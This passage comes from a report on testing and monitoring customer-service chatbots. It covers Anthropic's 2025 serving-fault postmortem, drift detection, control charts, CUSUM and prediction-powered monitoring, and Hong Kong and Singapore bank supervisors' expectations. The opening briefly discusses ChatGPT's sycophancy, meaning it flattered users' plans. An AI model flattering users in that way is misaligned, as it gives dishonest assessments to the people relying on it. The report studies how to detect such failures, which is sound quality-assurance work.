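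To investigate the business-plan complaint, the team could take 100 requests in which users present a plan or decision and have the old and new versions answer each one. Reviewers would score the answers without knowing which version wrote them. The earlier formula for comparing two periods gives 100 answers per version about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in flattery from 10% to 25%. At four minutes per answer, four reviewers could finish in an afternoon. The sample would be too small to detect a slight increase, but a slight increase is a weaker reason to hold back an update.

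Someone also needs the authority to delay the launch while this happens. OpenAI promised to "explicitly approve model behavior for each launch" but did not say who would do this. It should be a named person whose performance targets don't depend on usage, with the power to stop a release for, say, two working days. After that, they would either approve the update or explain in writing what has to change. A short delay does little harm when the existing version still works, and the time limit prevents a vague objection from holding up an update indefinitely.

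The company should record every objection and whether it proved correct. After a few dozen updates, it would know how often its testers are right and which of them notice faults that the other tests miss.

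## Claude in August and September 2025, and how a fall in quality is detected

A few months after OpenAI made ChatGPT sycophantic by changing how it trained the model, Anthropic's Claude models started giving worse answers, although Anthropic had not retrained them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the decline to three faults in the software and servers that run the models. Users began complaining in early August 2025, but Anthropic did not fix the first fault until 4 September.

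### Three overlapping faults

| Fault | Models and dates | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; main fix on 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August–2 September | Not published |
| Most probable word dropped | Haiku 3.5, until 4 September; probably Opus 3, until 12 September; possibly Sonnet 4 | Not published |

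The first fault sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming feature that would let Claude read inputs of up to a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among its servers caused many more to go to the wrong servers. A user's follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some people got repeated poor answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. The fault barely affected customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services.

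The second fault was a wrong setting that occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and code might contain obvious syntax errors.

The third problem came from a repair to the software that listed the most probable next words for Claude to choose from. The software used 16-bit numbers for some steps and more precise 32-bit numbers for others. Two words with probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4008 would both become about 0.4004 in the 16-bit format, so different parts of the software could rank the words differently. Sometimes the most probable word then disappeared from the list. Anthropic had worked around this in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding another bug. To save time, the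 software used an approximate method to find the most probable words, and for certain batch sizes that method returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug could appear or disappear when engineers switched on their debugging tools.

### Why tests and complaints did not settle the matter

Before a change reaches all users, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety tests, has engineers try the model, and releases the change to a small group. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A benchmark that scores only the final answer misses a wrong word that the model later corrects. The scores also varied too much between runs to reveal a small decline.

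The first fault would have been hard to detect from an overall error rate. If 5% of Claude's answers normally contained an error and every misrouted answer was wrong, misrouting 0.8% of requests would have raised the error rate only to 5.8%. By the earlier formula for comparing two periods, a team would need about 13,800 reviews in each period to detect that rise. It would need far fewer if it compared the servers with each other. If misrouted answers were wrong 25% of the time and the rest 5%, reviewing about 50 answers from each kind of server would probably reveal the difference. An organisation should therefore log which server, model version and prompt produced each answer, so that it can make such comparisons when something seems wrong.

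Complaints were also hard to interpret, because in early August they looked like the usual variation in feedback, and later the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. Negative reports rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the routine server change, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, found the episode notable because complaints about a declining model often turn out to be unfounded.

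Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. This protects users, but it kept engineers from examining many of the bad answers needed to reproduce the bugs. An organisation can reduce this conflict by running its own test questions, which contain no customer data, through the live service, and by asking customers who complain for permission to read their conversations.

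Engineers undid the second change on 2 September. They undid the third change one model at a time, and included Sonnet 4 as a precaution although they could not reproduce the bug there. On 12 September Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, that it had identified the causes. The company added a test for unexpected characters, replaced the approximate method with an exact one, and developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions of the software. It promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users, and to build tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy.

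### Four sources of drift

Claude's answers changed because the system changed, but a chatbot's measured quality can also fall because customers ask different questions, the facts change, or the reviewers change.

| What changed | Example | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| The questions | Customers start asking about a new savings account | More questions unlike those from an earlier period |
| The model, prompt or software | A supplier updates the model | Stored questions that used to pass now fail, although the documents are the same |
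| The documents or facts | The bank raises a loan charge | Experts find out-of-date answers, mostly on one subject |
| The reviewers or LLM judge | New reviewers are stricter | Different verdicts on the same old answers |

A change in the mix of questions can raise the overall error rate even if the chatbot handles each subject as well as before. In the earlier example, a bank's chatbot got 10% of loan answers and 2% of other answers wrong. The overall rate was 2.8% when loans made up 10% of traffic, and it would be 4.4% if they grew to 30%. To recognise this, the bank has to compare error rates within each subject. Such a change may also explain part of the rise T-Tech saw after its launch.

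In April 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code's prompt to make it less wordy, telling the model to keep text between its actions to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless a task needed more. Weeks of internal testing showed no decline. After complaints, engineers tested a broader set of tasks while removing the prompt's lines one at a time, and found that the instruction had reduced one score by 3%. They withdrew it four days after its release, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

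Two earlier changes had added to the complaints. In March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to save time. Its tests had shown slightly worse results, which it accepted until users objected. Then a bug made Claude Code discard its earlier reasoning at every turn in sessions that had once been idle for over an hour. The bug was hard to reproduce, partly because of a server experiment that ran only inside the company. An unrelated change to how the program displays Claude's reasoning also hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested versions meant for the public. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use exactly the version the public gets. The company had promised better evaluations after the faults of 2025, but all three changes still reached users. These changes were in the product rather than the servers, and the episode suggests that improving the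 tests after one failure gives limited protection against a different kind.

Changed facts are easy to miss because the chatbot may be working as before. When Which? tested consumer chatbots on money questions, ChatGPT sent people with lost pensions to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists. Copilot and Google's AI overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. A regression test will keep passing if its stored ideal answer is as out of date as the document, so each document needs an owner who also checks the matching test questions.

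The fourth source affects only the measurement. Suppose 6% of answers contain an error, and reviewers who used to notice 70% of errors learn to notice 90%. The recorded error rate rises from 4.2% to 5.4%, even though the answers are no worse. To check for this, the team can slip 50 or 100 old answers into the reviewers' ordinary work and compare the new verdicts with the old ones. It should do the same with an LLM judge whenever the supplier updates the judge's model.

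### Asking the same questions every day

The simplest way to detect a changed system is to rerun a regression test on a schedule, even when nobody has knowingly changed anything. *PRISM* (Chaitanya and Gundakaram, 2026) describes how the chatbot company Yellow.ai did this for 35 customer-service agents. A language model wrote test conversations from each agent's business requirements, and the agent's operators edited them. Each test contained a customer's messages, invented results for any records the agent looked up, and a list of criteria, such as checking a product's details before asking why the customer wanted to cancel. An LLM judge read the resulting conversation and passed it only if it met every criterion. If a previously passing test failed, the program proposed a change to the prompt for the operator to review.

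The agents had 52 tests each on average. Over three weeks, the program ran each agent's full set every day, and 728 of the 735 runs had no failures. The other seven involved four agents, and the program repaired each failure within a day. Chaitanya and Gundakaram call the result 99% production reliability, but the figure is the share of test runs without a failure and doesn't measure how many customers got a correct answer. The repair rate also excludes regressions that the tests missed.

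The seven failures may not all have been drift, either, because a model can fail a test once by chance and the runs contained about 38,000 test conversations. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* shows how such variation looks to outside testers. The British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026, and its staff scored the repeated answers to 22 of them by hand. Many answers were reliable, but in a handful of cases a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer. Some chatbots also presented old information as current, or gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere.

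If a chatbot gets a question right 90% of the time and is asked it once a day, it will answer wrongly on about seven days in ten weeks, even if nothing about the system changes. To distinguish these chance errors from a lasting fault, the team can ask each question five times a day and raise an alarm only if at least three answers are wrong. This reduces the daily chance of a false alarm from 10% to just under 1%. If the chatbot starts to get the question wrong 60% of the time, the alarm will go off on about two days out of three.

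Test questions should take the same route as customers' messages. After a separate Full Fact test of misinformation, Google objected that Full Fact had reached outdated Gemini models through a developer channel that did not represent how most people use AI. Yellow.ai ran its tests on a simulation of its platform, which would not reveal a broken document search or a fault in the live connection to customers' records. Even a live test can miss a fault that affects few requests. On the first day of Claude's routing fault, a set of 50 test questions would have had a 33% chance of including at least one misrouted request. Running the set daily for a week would have raised that chance to 94%, though the model might still have answered the misrouted questions correctly.

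A fixed set also cannot cover questions that its writers did not think of. For *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, researchers wrote 150 new questions a day from that day's BBC News reports and put them to six chatbots, for two weeks in February 2026. New questions test whether a chatbot keeps up with events, but a low score one day may just mean that the questions were harder. A bank could keep its fixed set and add a few questions each week about the documents it has just changed.

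### Comparing the questions themselves

A team can detect new kinds of question by comparing recent messages with earlier ones. Software turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A program then groups the embeddings of several thousand messages from a period when experts found the answers acceptable. Each week, the program assigns each new message to the nearest group, or to a separate category if it is far from every group, and calculates each group's share of that week's messages.

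| Group | Earlier share | This week's share |
|---|---|---|
| Cards | 40% | 35% |
| Loans | 30% | 25% |
| Fraud | 20% | 15% |
| Far from every group | 10% | 25% |

One measure of the total change is the population stability index, which banks also use to monitor credit-scoring models. For each group it multiplies the change in share by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old, and then adds up the results:

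Σ (new − old) × ln(new / old)

The last row contributes 0.15 × ln(2.5), or 0.137, and the other three together add 0.030, so the index is 0.17. By a common rule of thumb, values from 0.1 to 0.25 indicate a moderate change and higher values indicate a large one. Holidays and paydays also change what customers ask, so the team should first measure how much the index varies between ordinary weeks.

The number only helps the team decide where to look, so someone still has to read a sample of the messages in the last row, which might be about a new savings account or come from people trying to manipulate the chatbot. The comparison also doesn't measure whether the answers are right. The chatbot may handle the new questions well. The index will also stay at zero if the chatbot's answers about loan charges become wrong while customers keep asking about them in the same way.

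### A control chart of expert-found errors

Neither method measures how often real customers get wrong answers. For that the team needs experts to review a random sample every week, and a rule for deciding when a bad week is more than chance. A control chart supplies one. The team plots each week's error rate and raises an alarm if it goes beyond a limit, usually three standard errors above the normal rate:

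limit = *p* + 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here *p* is the normal error rate, measured over a period when quality was acceptable, and *n* is the number of answers reviewed. With a normal error rate of 5% and 200 reviews a week, the standard error is 1.54 percentage points and the limit is 9.6%. Reviewers normally find about ten errors a week, and 20 or more trigger the alarm.

If nothing changes, that happens in about 0.27% of weeks, or once in seven years. The chance of a false alarm in a year is about 13%, compared with 93% for a team that runs a test with a 5% false-alarm risk every week. The weekly plan worked out earlier also includes 200 random reviews, but it oversamples high-risk answers, so its overall rate is less precise and its limit would be about 10.2%.

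The chart also has a lower limit of 0.4%. A week with no errors would fall below it, more likely because reviewers had hurried than because the answers had suddenly improved.

A three-sigma chart detects large changes well. If the error rate jumps from 5% to 15%, the chart has about a 98% chance of raising an alarm in the first week. If the rate doubles to 10%, the chance is 53% a week. But if it rises to 7%, the chance is only about 7% a week, and an alarm takes more than 14 weeks on average. At 20,000 answers a week, that delay would mean over 5,000 additional wrong answers.

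### Adding up small rises

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, finds small lasting rises sooner because it carries evidence over from one week to the next. The team first decides what rise it wants to detect, say from 5% to 7%. In 200 reviews, that is a rise from 10 errors to 14. It then takes the midpoint, 12, and each week adds the number of errors above 12 to a running total or subtracts the number below. The total never goes below zero, so good weeks long ago cannot offset bad weeks now:

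new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + errors − 12)

The alarm comes when the total reaches 12. That threshold happens to equal the midpoint here, but the team chooses it separately, to set how often false alarms occur. This one gives a false alarm about once in eight years, much like the control chart. Suppose the bank's reviewers find these errors:

| Week | Errors in 200 answers | Errors minus 12 | Running total |
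|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | 15 | +3 | 3 |
| 4 | 13 | +1 | 4 |
| 5 | 16 | +4 | 8 |
| 6 | 11 | −1 | 7 |
| 7 | 17 | +5 | 12, alarm |

No single week comes near the control chart's limit of 20 errors, but the average error rate from week 3 onwards is 7.2%. The total was last at zero in week 2, which suggests that the trouble began around week 3, so the team can first examine the changes made around then.

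If the true rate rises to 7%, this chart takes about six weeks on average to raise an alarm, less than half as long as the control chart takes. If the rate doubles to 10%, both take about two weeks. A team can run both on the same reviews, though this produces slightly more false alarms. Neither is much use for critical errors, which should be rare enough for someone to investigate every one.

### Combining a few human labels with many automated ones

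Both charts depend on 200 expert reviews a week, which a smaller organisation may not be able to afford. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, propose a method that needs fewer reviews because it adds an automated judge's verdicts. It uses the prediction-powered estimate described in connection with Nubank, which corrects the judge's estimate of the error rate using a small sample that people have also labelled.

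The method works in these steps:

1. Before launch, the team estimates the chatbot's normal error rate and calculates an upper bound for it. It also decides how large a rise it will tolerate.
2. In each period after launch, people label a few random answers and the judge labels those and many others. The team calculates a corrected error rate for the period.
3. It averages the corrected rates of all periods since launch.
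4. It subtracts a margin of error to get a lower bound for that average. The margin allows for the fact that the team will look at the result again and again.
5. It raises an alarm if the lower bound is higher than the upper bound from step 1 plus the tolerated rise.

Suppose the upper bound on the normal rate is 6% and the bank tolerates a rise of two percentage points, so the alarm level is 8%. If the average since launch is 11% with a margin of 2.5 points, its lower bound is 8.5%. This is above 8%, so the alarm goes off.

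A CUSUM chart will eventually give a false alarm if the team runs it for long enough. Here the team sets the chance of ever getting one, however long it keeps monitoring. A poor judge delays the alarm but doesn't weaken this guarantee, because the human labels correct the judge's bias.

Zhang and colleagues describe the guarantee as assumption-free, meaning that it assumes nothing about the judge's accuracy or how traffic changes. It still requires that the human-labelled answers be a random sample of the traffic the judge scores, and that the reviewers' verdicts be correct. If reviewers label only flagged answers, or become stricter over time, the guarantee no longer applies. The team must also decide how much weight to give the judge using only data from earlier periods. The guarantee limits only false alarms, so a real decline may still go unnoticed for a long time.

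In the language-model experiment, Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model with about two billion parameters, answered questions from medical, general-knowledge and common-sense benchmarks. The benchmarks' answer keys stood in for human reviewers. At each step, the monitor received one answer with its true label and 15 with labels from another model. After 200 steps, the researchers started adding harder questions, which a larger model had also got wrong.

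| Event | Step |
|---|---|
| Harder questions begin | 200 |
| True average error rate passes the limit | 280 |
| Alarm with human and automated labels | About 500 |
| Alarm with human labels alone | About 530 |

The automated labels therefore shortened the delay by 12%, from about 250 steps to 220. The delay was shorter with a better judge. The alarm came at about step 450 on average when GPT-4.1 supplied the labels, compared with 509 for the weakest judge tested. In runs without harmful drift, false alarms stayed below the 15% the researchers had allowed.

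This is weak evidence about customer-service chatbots. The drift was simulated, the model was far smaller than those most companies use, and each question had a known right answer. Without an answer key, an expert and a judge assessing a reply about a loan can disagree about what counts as an error.

The long average is also a drawback for a chatbot that has been running for some time. If the error rate is 5% for 40 weeks and then jumps to 15%, the average since launch does not pass 8% until the 18th week after the jump, and the alarm comes later still. A control chart with 200 reviews a week would very probably catch this jump in the first week. Zhang and colleagues designed their method for lasting declines and point to other methods for sudden ones. A bank could restart the average every few months, but each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm. The two charts are the better choice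 for a team with enough experts for 200 reviews a week. The combined method suits a team that can do only a few dozen and has already checked its judge against people.

### After an alarm

The team should first confirm the rise on a fresh random sample. The weeks that set off the alarm probably exaggerate the problem, because an alarm is more likely when the count is high by chance. A new sample avoids this bias but may be too small to settle the question. About 185 extra reviews give an 80% chance of confirming a rise from 5% to 10%, but the same chance of confirming a rise to 7% requires about 1,000. For a small rise, the team should therefore start looking for the cause at once. If customers could lose money, it should restrict the chatbot before confirming the rise.

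To find the cause, the team can rerun the stored questions, compare error rates by subject and by software version, and have reviewers rescore old answers. Then it has to find the step that failed in individual conversations. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes this easier, built for customer service at a financial platform. For each message, the system records how it classified the request, which business rules applied, which help articles the search found, how it ranked them and which one the language model chose. From this record, or trace, reviewers can tell whether the right article was missing, ranked too low, or available but not chosen.

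On 309 past questions, the search put the right article among its first 50 results 97% of the time, but the ranking step placed it first only 56% of the time. The language model then read the top 20 and chose correctly for 81% of the questions. Replacing that model with GPT-4o changed the result by less than one percentage point, so the team improved the ranking instead. On separate conversations, the new ranking placed the right article first for 79% of the questions that had one, up from 69%. Accuracy over whole conversations rose from 86.5% to 88.5%, a gain of four conversations out of 200, which could be chance. It reached 92.5% when the team also trained the language model on pairs of good and bad choices from earlier failures.

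Wu and colleagues built this process to improve a new agent, but a team could use the same traces after an alarm. When the agent cannot resolve a conversation, a member of the support staff takes over and sees the articles and rules the agent had in front of it. The staff member marks the right article, or reports that none exists. That verdict determines the repair:

- If the article is missing, someone writes it.
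- If the system ranked it too low, the example goes into the ranking step's training data.
- If a business rule misled the agent, someone corrects the rule.
- If the model had the right article and chose another, the example helps to retrain the model's choice.

The team doesn't let any trace change the live system automatically. It first replays stored conversations with the proposed repair and adopts the repair only if the results are satisfactory. The queue is drawn from unresolved conversations, so it misses customers who believe a confident wrong answer and never ask for a person. The team therefore also has to add errors from its random sample to the queue.

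After the launch, reviewers found 89.5% of 1,508 conversations with the new agent accurate, compared with 79.0% of 1,508 with the older system. Customers reached the two systems through different entry points instead of being assigned at random, so part of the difference may come from the questions they asked.

While the team looks for a lasting repair, it can limit the damage. If a new model, prompt or piece of software caused the decline, the quickest remedy is to restore the previous version, as Anthropic did. That requires keeping the old version ready to run, with its prompt and settings. Restoring it does not help if the facts have changed or customers are asking new questions. The bank can then limit what the chatbot answers, for example by passing all questions about loan charges to staff until someone has corrected the document. It should tell the staff beforehand, because 2,000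 loan questions a week could overwhelm them.

Each confirmed failure then goes into the regression test with a corrected ideal answer. The team should add several wordings of the question, because a repair that works for one may fail for another. It should also withhold some failures from whoever is making the repair. If the chatbot passes only the examples its developers worked from, they may have taught it those answers without fixing the fault. Wu and colleagues withheld their 200 test conversations in this way, using them to train neither the ranking nor the model's choices.

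## Hong Kong and Singapore: what bank supervisors require of customer-facing chatbots

T-Tech chose its own 5% limit on critical errors, and Nubank decided how closely a judge had to agree with its analysts. A bank also answers to its supervisor. In Hong Kong and Singapore, supervisors have told banks to validate their AI systems and keep people accountable for them, but have let the banks decide much of the detail.

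### The Hong Kong circular

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the territory's banks, wrote to them in August 2024 about generative AI, the kind that produces new text or images. The HKMA's *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers any such system that customers deal with, including chatbots. These are its main points for a chatbot:

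| Subject | What the bank should do | Limits and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Define clearly what the system is for, so that nobody uses it for anything else | None |
| Validation | Validate the model properly | No method or pass mark |
| Human in the loop | Keep a person in control, so that outputs are accurate and not misleading | Applies particularly in the "early stage", which has no stated length |
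| Opting out | Let customers avoid the AI and ask for a person to intervene | Early stage only, and "as far as practicable" |
| Accountability | Hold the board and senior management accountable for everything the AI decides or does | None |

The HKMA calls these "guiding principles" and writes that it "expects" banks to follow them or that banks "should". *Hong Kong Monetary Authority Issues Guidance on Gen-AI Use in Customer-Facing Applications* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Gibson Dunn, lists them as "requirements", a stronger term. The clearest legal duty in the circular comes from Hong Kong's privacy ordinance, which applies if the chatbot handles personal data. Still, a bank that ignored the principles would probably have to explain why to the HKMA.

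The HKMA does not expressly say that validation must come before launch, though validation could hardly be proper if customers were the first to test the chatbot. The circular also does not mention monitoring or retesting after a change. It refers banks to a separate set of principles from 2019 for guidance on managing AI risks.

The HKMA defines "hallucination" more broadly than PwC did in Singapore. PwC used the term for claims it could not find in the documents. The HKMA also includes realistic-looking answers that are incomplete or lack important information, so GOV.UK Chat's accurate but incomplete answer about rental income could count as a hallucination in Hong Kong.

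The HKMA also wants outcomes to be consistent and not disadvantage any group of customers. A bank could therefore compare its chatbot's error rates in Chinese and English. It would need to review about 435 answers in each language to distinguish a 5% error rate from a 10% one.

If a bank can't offer an opt-out, it should give customers a way to request a review of the AI's "decisions". This works better for a rejected loan application than for a chatbot's answer, because a customer who is told the wrong early repayment charge may not realise it is wrong. If they find out later, the bank will need a record of what the chatbot told them.

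### What "human in the loop" can mean

The HKMA explains the phrase as "having human to retain control in the decision-making process". An employee clearly has that control when they read an AI-drafted letter before sending it. In the HKMA's *Survey on Consumer Protection in respect of the Use of Big Data*, carried out in May 2024, 39% of 28 institutions were using generative AI or planning to. Most uses were internal, and those involving customers were largely limited to drafting replies and helping with marketing material.

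When a chatbot replies in seconds, employees have no time to read its answers first. A bank could have staff approve every answer anyway, keep someone on call to take over conversations, or have experts review a sample later. Suppose a chatbot gives 20,000 answers a week and 1,000 of them are wrong. Assume that staff notice 70% of the errors they read, that approving an answer takes one minute and reviewing it later takes four, and that customers ask to speak to a person after 10% of the wrong answers.

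| Arrangement | Wrong answers left uncorrected | Staff time per week |
|---|---|---|
| Staff approve every answer | 300 | 333 hours |
| A person takes over on request | 900 | Depends on the number of requests |
| Experts review a random 300 later | About 990 | 20 hours |

The last figure assumes that when the experts find a wrong answer, the bank contacts the customer who received it. The table doesn't count the main benefit of a later review, which is that it helps the bank prevent more wrong answers.

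Having a person approve every answer fits the HKMA's wording best, because that person controls each output before it can mislead anyone. It also takes nine or ten full-time staff, makes customers wait, and turns the chatbot into a drafting tool. Approvers who see 19 good drafts for every bad one may start approving them without checking carefully.

Having a person take over only when a customer asks is the weakest reading of the HKMA's human-in-the-loop principle. The HKMA covers the customer's right to human intervention separately, under fairness, so the principle would add little if a handover on request satisfied both. A bank has a stronger case for meeting the principle if the system itself passes certain subjects, such as suspected fraud, to staff, because the bank then decides when a person takes control.

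It is less clear whether reviewing answers after customers have received them counts as having a human in the loop, since the expert cannot control what the customer has already been told. But the HKMA also mentions human in the loop as a way to remove bias "during the validation and review process", which suggests that people can be in the loop without approving each answer. They would control whether the chatbot stays in service, which subjects it handles and what needs correcting. The wording arguably allows this for an established chatbot. It seems harder to read it as allowing this for a new one, because the stated purpose is to make sure outputs are accurate and the experts would leave 98.5% of them unread.

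The HKMA wants safeguards to match the risk, so a bank could reasonably combine these arrangements. In the earlier weekly plan, 3,000 of the 20,000 answers concerned loan charges, fraud or missed payments. Staff would need 50 hours a week to approve only those, at a minute each, while the routine answers could go out immediately and be sampled. The bank would also need to check how many risky questions its software had classed as routine.

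### When to relax human control

The circular has no test for when the early stage ends, but a bank could set one before launch, using the approvers' verdicts. If they find no critical errors in 373 randomly chosen drafts about loans, the bank can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such drafts contain one, even if the approvers miss one critical error in five. The bank should choose the drafts in advance, because even a poor chatbot will eventually produce 373 good ones in a row.

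The bank could then let the chatbot answer loan questions without approval while staff continue to approve answers about fraud. If the bank changes the model, it would be sensible to require approval again until the new version passes the same test.

### What the sandbox adds

The HKMA and Cyberport, a Hong Kong technology hub, also run a generative AI sandbox where banks can try out systems in a controlled setting. Participants get early feedback from supervisors, according to the HKMA's *Arrangement for Generative A.I. Sandbox* (2024). The first group, which finished in October 2025, had ten banks and 15 projects chosen from more than 40 proposals.

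The HKMA's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025) reports that banks typically divided their prepared data into three parts. They trained the model on 70% or 80%, used another 10% or 20% to choose between versions, and held back about 10% for a final test. The HKMA describes this last part as a proxy for real-world performance.

Holding data back prevents a bank from testing the model on examples it has already learned from. But the 10% figure describes common practice, not a recommended sample size, and may leave very little to test on. With 1,000 examples, the final test would contain only 100, and those may differ from what customers ask.

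The report also gives examples of data preparation that an expert would want to check. One bank used a program to copy its whole public website into a searchable store without human involvement. The HKMA praises the copy for being complete and faithful to the site, but that means it would also include any out-of-date pages. Another technique replaces synonyms with one standard term. In the HKMA's example, "overdraft", "credit line" and "credit facility" all become "overdraft facility". Some credit lines are not overdrafts, so a chatbot built on such data could give a customer the terms of the wrong product.

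HSBC tested a customer chatbot in the HKMA's sandbox. HSBC (2025) reported that the tests confirmed the chatbot could handle customer interactions "without requiring escalation to human agents", and added that a chatbot needs proper risk assessment and controls. The HKMA has therefore supported trials of chatbots that work without a handover, at least in a controlled setting, but that doesn't give banks permission to launch one without human control.

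*Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (HKMA, 2025), the letter that accompanied the report, describes the report as giving guidance on evaluating outputs and on monitoring. The HKMA only "encourages" banks to use the report, so it is advice rather than a new expectation. A second group of banks is to look more closely at using AI to manage the risks of AI. The HKMA will have some experience of its own, since it unveiled a pilot chatbot at the event where it presented the report (HKMA, 2025).

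### Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, issued its final guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and every kind of AI. MAS is phasing them in, according to *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026). Institutions should meet the expectations on oversight and risk-management systems from 7 October 2027. They have until 7 October 2028 to meet those on staff capability and on controls over an AI system's life cycle, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The life-cycle controls matter most for testing a chatbot, and a bank that launches one now has almost two years to meet them.

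Singapore's guidelines, like the HKMA's principles, are supervisory expectations. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the main ones: institutions should assign clear accountability for AI risks, manage those risks throughout the system's life, manage risks from outside suppliers, and take measures in proportion to the risk. The list does not include a customer's right to reach a person, which Hong Kong's circular states explicitly.

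The life-cycle controls in the November 2025 draft covered testing, monitoring, change management and human oversight, according to MAS's announcement, republished as Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025). The amount of testing was to depend on how much harm the system could do, and institutions were to review regularly whether their human oversight was working, according to a law firm's summary, Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*. That review would be useful for the approvers discussed above. A bank could use known errors to test whether they are paying attention, as it would with its other reviewers.

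Managing changes is harder when another company owns the model. Most of the generative AI applications in the HKMA's survey came ready-made from outside suppliers. MAS holds institutions accountable for AI in the services they deliver, even if a third party developed or runs it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). A bank in Singapore therefore can't blame its supplier for a wrong answer, much as Air Canada couldn't blame its chatbot. It would be wise for the bank to get the supplier's agreement to announce model updates, and to run its own regression test on a schedule in case the supplier doesn't announce one.

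Banks in Singapore can also draw on practical guidance published before the final text. MAS released a toolkit developed with 24 firms in March 2026, and the country's banking association published a handbook on guardrails for generative AI four days later, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*. MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on AI agents. Any new guidance could affect support agents like Nubank's, which can order a new card as well as answer questions about it.

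### Whether supervisors should set the numbers

Neither the HKMA's circular nor the main expectations that MAS announced include a sample size, error limit or review frequency. A single figure for every institution would be hard to reconcile with MAS's guidelines, which are meant to be adapted to each firm's risks. Singapore's Starter Kit suggests sizes for test sets, but it is voluntary and comes from a different agency.

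Supervisors have good reasons to let each bank set its own review percentages and error limits. A chatbot that finds the nearest branch needs less testing than one that explains loan charges. Requiring every bank to review the same percentage of answers would mean too few reviews at small banks and too many at large ones. A common error limit means little unless all banks define critical errors and settle disagreements between reviewers in the same way. Banks might also do no more than any required minimum.

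Tan reports that respondents to MAS's consultation expressed "strong support" for an approach based on principles and proportionate to risk. One respondent, ASIFMA (2026), an association of financial firms in Asia, backed MAS's aim of promoting responsible AI while protecting consumers and financial stability. Firms that will pay for testing have a reason to prefer flexibility, but their argument may still be right.

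A word like "proper" gives a supervisor little to enforce. A bank could read 20 conversations, find nothing wrong and call its chatbot validated, even though one answer in ten might contain a critical error. Customers can't see how much testing a bank did, so they can't choose a bank that tests more carefully. Without a common minimum standard for testing, a supervisor would also struggle to compare banks, since one might report an error rate from a random sample and another from customer complaints.

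A supervisor could avoid most of these problems by setting a minimum amount of evidence and letting each bank set its own error limit. It might ask every bank whose chatbot discusses charges, credit or fraud to have experts review at least 300 randomly chosen answers on those subjects each quarter. At four minutes each, that is 20 hours' work, which even a small bank could manage. The bank would define a critical error and set its limit beforehand, then report how many critical errors it found and a confidence interval for the error rate. The supervisor should not require zero errors, since many good chatbots would fail. Banks with riskier chatbots would have to review more answers, and the supervisor could ask any bank with a loose limit to justify it.
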